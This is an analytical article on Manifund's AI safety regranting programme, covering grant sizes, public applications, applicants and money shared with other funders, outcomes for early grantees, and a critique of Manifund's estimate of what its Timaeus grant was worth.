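These grants made up about a tenth of the money Manifund had regranted by July 2026. Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to established organisations, and to come from a single, very busy regrantor. He thought the money was well spent but doubted that regranting had added much. Hendrycks disputed the criticism of his grant because the project had just launched. Gleave said SaferAI was one of very few effective policy groups in the EU and couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy.

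Large grants still matter a lot at Manifund. In the latest cycle the eight best-funded projects received about $140,000 each on average, above the level at which Chen had said voting made sense. Some of these projects, including Forethought, had backing from several regrantors, which provides a kind of second opinion. But regrantors can also delay each other. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over projects everyone liked, with each regrantor hoping someone else would pay. A pooled fund doesn't have this problem, and Lightcone Commons avoids it by splitting the cost automatically.

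Publicity has clear benefits for some applicants. In the first week after the 2023 launch, Manifund gained seven new donors, and one of its proposals reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The drawbacks are much harder to measure, because people who don't want to apply in public don't appear on the site. Gooen gave the example of someone asking for help with medical expenses. Another commenter pointed out that publicity is worse for people with rare names, since anyone who searches for them will find the application. Chen replied that almost no information should be private, apart from things like instructions for making bombs, and that applicants could always go to other funders, but he put the chance that Manifund would change its policy within a year at about 30%.

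That answer depends on other funders being open and willing. In 2025, after the LTFF's decline, there were few places to send someone who wanted a small private grant. TAIF now offers to keep sensitive grants out of its public database, and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can limit who sees their notes. The proposal for Manifund's Epoch grant was public but left out most of the details for confidentiality, so other funders learned little from it. Frank criticism is also rare in the field. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* noted that it takes thick skin to criticise people in such a tight-knit group. Manifund's public reasons are therefore likely to be kinder than what regrantors tell each other in private.

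The views also differ on what the field lacks. In 2023 Manifund lacked the money to fund the promising regrantors on its waiting list. By 2026 many people expected a surge in donations from AI company staff, and EA Funds cited an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors plan to give. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, argues that the field needs more grantmakers, since only 30 to 60 people do the job worldwide. The LTFF's unspent $3.7 million is consistent with that view. But the LTFF's outgoing head thought the field would gain less from more hours of evaluation than from people who notice important ideas that others have missed.

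EA Funds and Chen instead expect a shortage of good projects, especially of organisations and people able to found them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, saw both problems. A shortage of grantmakers held back his team, but when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The supply of good projects may have improved since. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF's 2026 round had much better opportunities than before. SFF recommended $63 million in that round, more than twice the top of its estimate, although a second wealthy funder had also joined.

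If judgement is scarce, regranting can help by using people who would never leave their jobs to become grantmakers. If projects are scarce, more budgets will help only when regrantors persuade people to start something, as Becker did with three of his grantees. If AI company staff become large donors, many of the people Manifund most wants as regrantors will have their own money. They would then need Manifund's contacts and help with paperwork more than a budget.

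## Applicants and grantees shared with other funders

Much of Manifund's activity involves other funders' applicants and money. Some applicants come to Manifund after another funder has turned them down, and some funders use the site to pay projects they found themselves. Several early grantees later raised far more elsewhere, and Manifund presents their success as its best evidence that small, early grants work.

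### How applicants move between funders

In 2023 Manifund could only advise people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders. According to Manifund (2024), Scott Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million to 33 projects in ACX Grants 2024, and unsuccessful applicants could use the same proposals to sell impact certificates. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of the rejected projects. Five retroactive funders agreed to award prizes in 2025: the next round of ACX Grants, SFF, the LTFF and two other funds run by EA Funds. They promised to judge each finished project as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed.

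The investors' offers valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total, so their $50,000 bought roughly a quarter of any prizes. To break even, they needed the five funders to pay out about $200,000. It is unclear how much the funders paid, if anything.

Manifund had lost some of its enthusiasm well before the prizes were due. So few investors took part that Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest. One of them received an extra $5,000, bringing the total to about $17,000, probably a third of all the money invested. The projects were also harder to judge than the original applicants because Alexander had already funded the obvious choices. Manifund said it had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

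In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Alexander said he hadn't been able to fully evaluate several AI alignment proposals and suggested that those applicants try OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

Similarly, at least 58 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed in grantmaking.ai's 2026 round got no money from it.

According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the platform takes in applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and its evaluators can also recommend organisations that haven't applied. When the LTFF closed, its managers moved almost all of its applications to the Lightcone Commons round, with the applicants' consent, along with most of the remaining money. Lightcone Commons can pay individuals and companies, so it can fund the kind of applicant the LTFF used to support. A proposal written for a small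 regrant can now reach people advising on about $45 million in funding.

This saves applicants work, but they get fewer independent opinions than there are funders, because a person they fail to convince at one funder may also evaluate them at the next. Lightcone Commons' evaluators include Lowe Lundin, who runs TAIF; Caleb Parikh, who advises TAIF; Alexander; and Richard Ngo, who gave $100,000 to one project as a Manifund regrantor in 2025.

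### Other funders' money on Manifund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no application form, so Manifund suggests that people seeking its grants post a proposal on Manifund. The fund made 17 grants through the site in 2025 and 28 in the first ten months of 2026, averaging about $100,000.

Manifund's totals include these grants. Without them, Manifund moved about $4.15 million in 2025 and $4.28 million in the first ten months of 2026, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase in its totals between the two periods came from one fund. According to Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, the fund gave $15 million in total in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, so only about a ninth of that money passes through Manifund.

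Manifund also hoped to pay out grants for EA Funds. Undated notes on Manifund's talks with Parikh describe a trial that would start with one or two public grants of about $30,000, followed by a private grant and then a month of grants from one fund. The notes also mention a possible merger.

The main difficulty was privacy, because EA Funds had made 32 of its roughly 300 grants privately in the previous year and Manifund's site was built to show everything. Austin Chen suggested charging 5% for public grants and perhaps 30% for private ones, which would take more work. If a tenth of grants were private, the average fee would be 7.5%. Parikh thought 30% was very high and would make EA Funds much less likely to use Manifund. The notes record only a plan, so they aren't evidence that Manifund ever paid EA Funds' grantees.

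Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists 29 projects under that label, which raised $344,000 between them. Applicants probably chose the label to show which fund their project might suit. It can't be a record of LTFF payments, because only nine of the projects raised any money. Some were also far from the LTFF's usual work, including an animal rights law journal and an Oregon ballot campaign to ban slaughter and hunting.

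Eight of the nine funded projects are also labelled as part of a separate programme. Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* says an anonymous donor paid for that programme. About $290,000 of the $344,000 went to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The sums that appear to belong to the LTFF itself are much smaller. One person gave the fund $50 through Manifund in July 2023, and the notes of Chen's talks with Parikh mention a balance of about $10,000.

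### Who funded the shared grantees first

The table separates money that Manifund's donors and regrantors gave at the start of a project from money they added later. Most of the figures come from Manifund.

| Grantee | Through Manifund | Earlier funding | Later funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None for research | SFF, $455,000 in autumn 2023; LTFF; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Coefficient Giving, $3.5M in 2025 |
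| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None | LTFF, Superalignment Fast Grants, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, SFF |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Unclear | Joined the UK AI Security Institute |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | No outside funding | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Unclear | More than $2M for Eleos AI, from Macroscopic, Longview and others |
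| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2M from Open Philanthropy and SFF | About $20M from investors in 2026 (Manifund's estimate) |
| MATS | $290,000, dates unclear | Already running | Unclear |

Manifund's grants most plausibly made a difference when they came before other funders' and were large for the recipient. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when Manifund's regrantors gave it $38,000 in stages. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff. Long, who called his $7,200 grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report, used it to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which went on to assess the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

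It is harder to credit Neuronpedia's $2,500 with the project's later results, because Neuronpedia began as a game and only afterward became a set of tools for looking inside AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use those tools. Bloom's $25,000 paid for six months of research, during which he released a widely used software library and began working with Neuronpedia.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, would almost certainly have existed without Manifund. It already had eight staff when it launched in May 2023, and Manifund's regrantors supplied only about a seventh of its first $2.3 million. Manifund admits that this makes Apollo a less exciting example. The MATS money also looks like a top-up, since the proposal was to support more researchers. Manifund says the first donation to MATS did orders of magnitude more good than another donation would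 now.

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. At its launch in October 2023, it said that its funding came from a Manifund grant and that it could use another $500,000. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, later said that the grant let the team start months earlier. Manifund now considers it its best grant. Rachel Weinberg, whose budget critics had objected to, was one of the four regrantors who funded it.

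Grantees have reasons to be polite about their funders, but Hoogland and Long both describe specific effects that are easy to believe. Larger funders that credit Manifund with influencing their own decisions are harder to find.

### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a start-up and its early donors as shareholders. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, in case Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, deserves much of the credit. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this estimate, Manifund's $143,000 contribution would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it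 had budgeted for regranting since the programme began.

The method works because a start-up's valuation is the money it raises divided by the share it sells. If donors bought the same share *s* in 2023 and 2026, the valuation rose from $599,700/*s* to $32 million/*s*, and *s* cancels out of the ratio between the two. But Timaeus never sold any shares, so there is no real *s* to check. If the 2026 donor had bought twice as large a share, the ratio would have been half as big.

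The result changes a lot when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Gain | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution's grant | 133-fold | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8M |
| Only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant counts | 36-fold | $5.15M |
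| New shares worth 20% of Timaeus are issued in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| Manifund's grant counts as a separate, earlier funding round | 224-fold | $32M |

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base and the other $52 million as conditional on hiring and the need for computing power. If only the guaranteed $108 million is counted, the Timaeus grant falls just short of repaying the whole regranting budget.

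The row about new shares reflects how start-ups usually raise money, with each round leaving earlier investors a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had sold 20% each year, Manifund's stake would have shrunk to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size by 2026. Manifund's figure leaves out this dilution, which is reasonable if later donors bought existing shares from the founders, as they could with impact certificates, but less so if Timaeus was meant to resemble an ordinary start-up.

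Two of the changes favour Manifund, so its figure isn't simply inflated. But the result can range from $3.8 million to $32 million, which is too uncertain to prove that one grant paid for the whole programme.

There is a more basic problem with using later funding to measure impact. Coefficient Giving was paying for work that Resolution planned to do, and the size of the grant partly reflects the cost of researchers and computing power. Coefficient Giving's grants have also grown in general. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that most of the funder's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks came in 2026, and that it often encourages grantees to consider how they could spend more. An equally promising group would probably have received much less in 2023, so part of the 53-fold gain comes from richer or bolder funders.

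The method would also give no value to some good work, because that work doesn't produce an organisation that could raise a bigger round. In January 2024, for example, Dan Hendrycks used $190,000 of his regranting budget to help a PhD student and an undergraduate build a set of 3,600 questions that test AI models for dangerous knowledge. Manifund lists the test among its greatest successes, and researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use it as a standard.

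Manifund's version also shows little about the benefit of being first, because it treats all of 2023 as one round. SFF paid after Manifund, but its $455,000 gets the same 53-fold gain and would now be worth about $24 million. When Timaeus applied to Manifund, it had no other funding but had already sent similar, broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and SFF agreed to fund it within months. Without Manifund, Timaeus would therefore probably have started later rather than not at all, unless the first grant helped persuade SFF.

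Hoogland's account fits this, since he credits Manifund with an earlier start. Manifund argues that a few months can matter a lot, and cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. A head start in 2023 would matter then only if Timaeus had kept it, and later funding could easily have affected Timaeus's pace more. Large funders can now be quick too. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after their first conversation.

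Choosing the best case afterwards is a smaller flaw because Manifund compares that one grant with the cost of the whole programme, as an investor might expect one success to cover many losses. But the estimate depends heavily on a single event. Before the merger, the same method would have compared the $599,700 from 2023 with Coefficient Giving's $3.5 million in 2025. That is a gain of about six-fold, which would make Manifund's stake worth roughly $830,000, less than a sixth of its regranting budget.

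In practice, Manifund's regrantors got none of these gains back to spend on other projects. A reader of Manifund's post suggested that larger funders repay smaller ones, which would be simpler than using shares. If a small funder gave $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave $500,000, $50,000 of the later grant would repay the small funder. This would reward people for backing projects that larger funders are likely to want, whereas now they have a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons already repays its direct grantors in a similar way, but only for grants made within its own system.

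### A weaker result from the same grantee

Manifund's list of successes has six entries, each a regrant or a pair of regrants. Manifund asked Claude to rank all its regrants in hindsight and used the first five and the eighth. Its dashboard of 201 projects shows what regrantors gave and why, but not how the work turned out, so the failures are hard to count.

One grant that achieved less than planned went to Timaeus. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to four safety problems. By then it had 6.5 full-time staff and had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Hoogland reported in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that Timaeus received only $80,680, or 12% of the request.

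Adam Gleave, one of the supporters, said he had not evaluated the research in depth and didn't want others to defer to him. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from his organisation's office space. Chen approved the grant and said Manifund generally accepts such conflicts if people declare them.

Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. He said the team hadn't attempted all four projects because of the funding shortfall and changes in research priorities. One led to a position paper and to later work presented at a major machine-learning conference. Another contributed to a study that Timaeus never published, although some of its ideas appeared in a paper funded by the UK AI Security Institute. Timaeus didn't start its planned study of the way long prompts can defeat a model's safety training.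 It also never built its proposed detector for hidden behaviours in AI models, but other researchers later succeeded with a closely related method.
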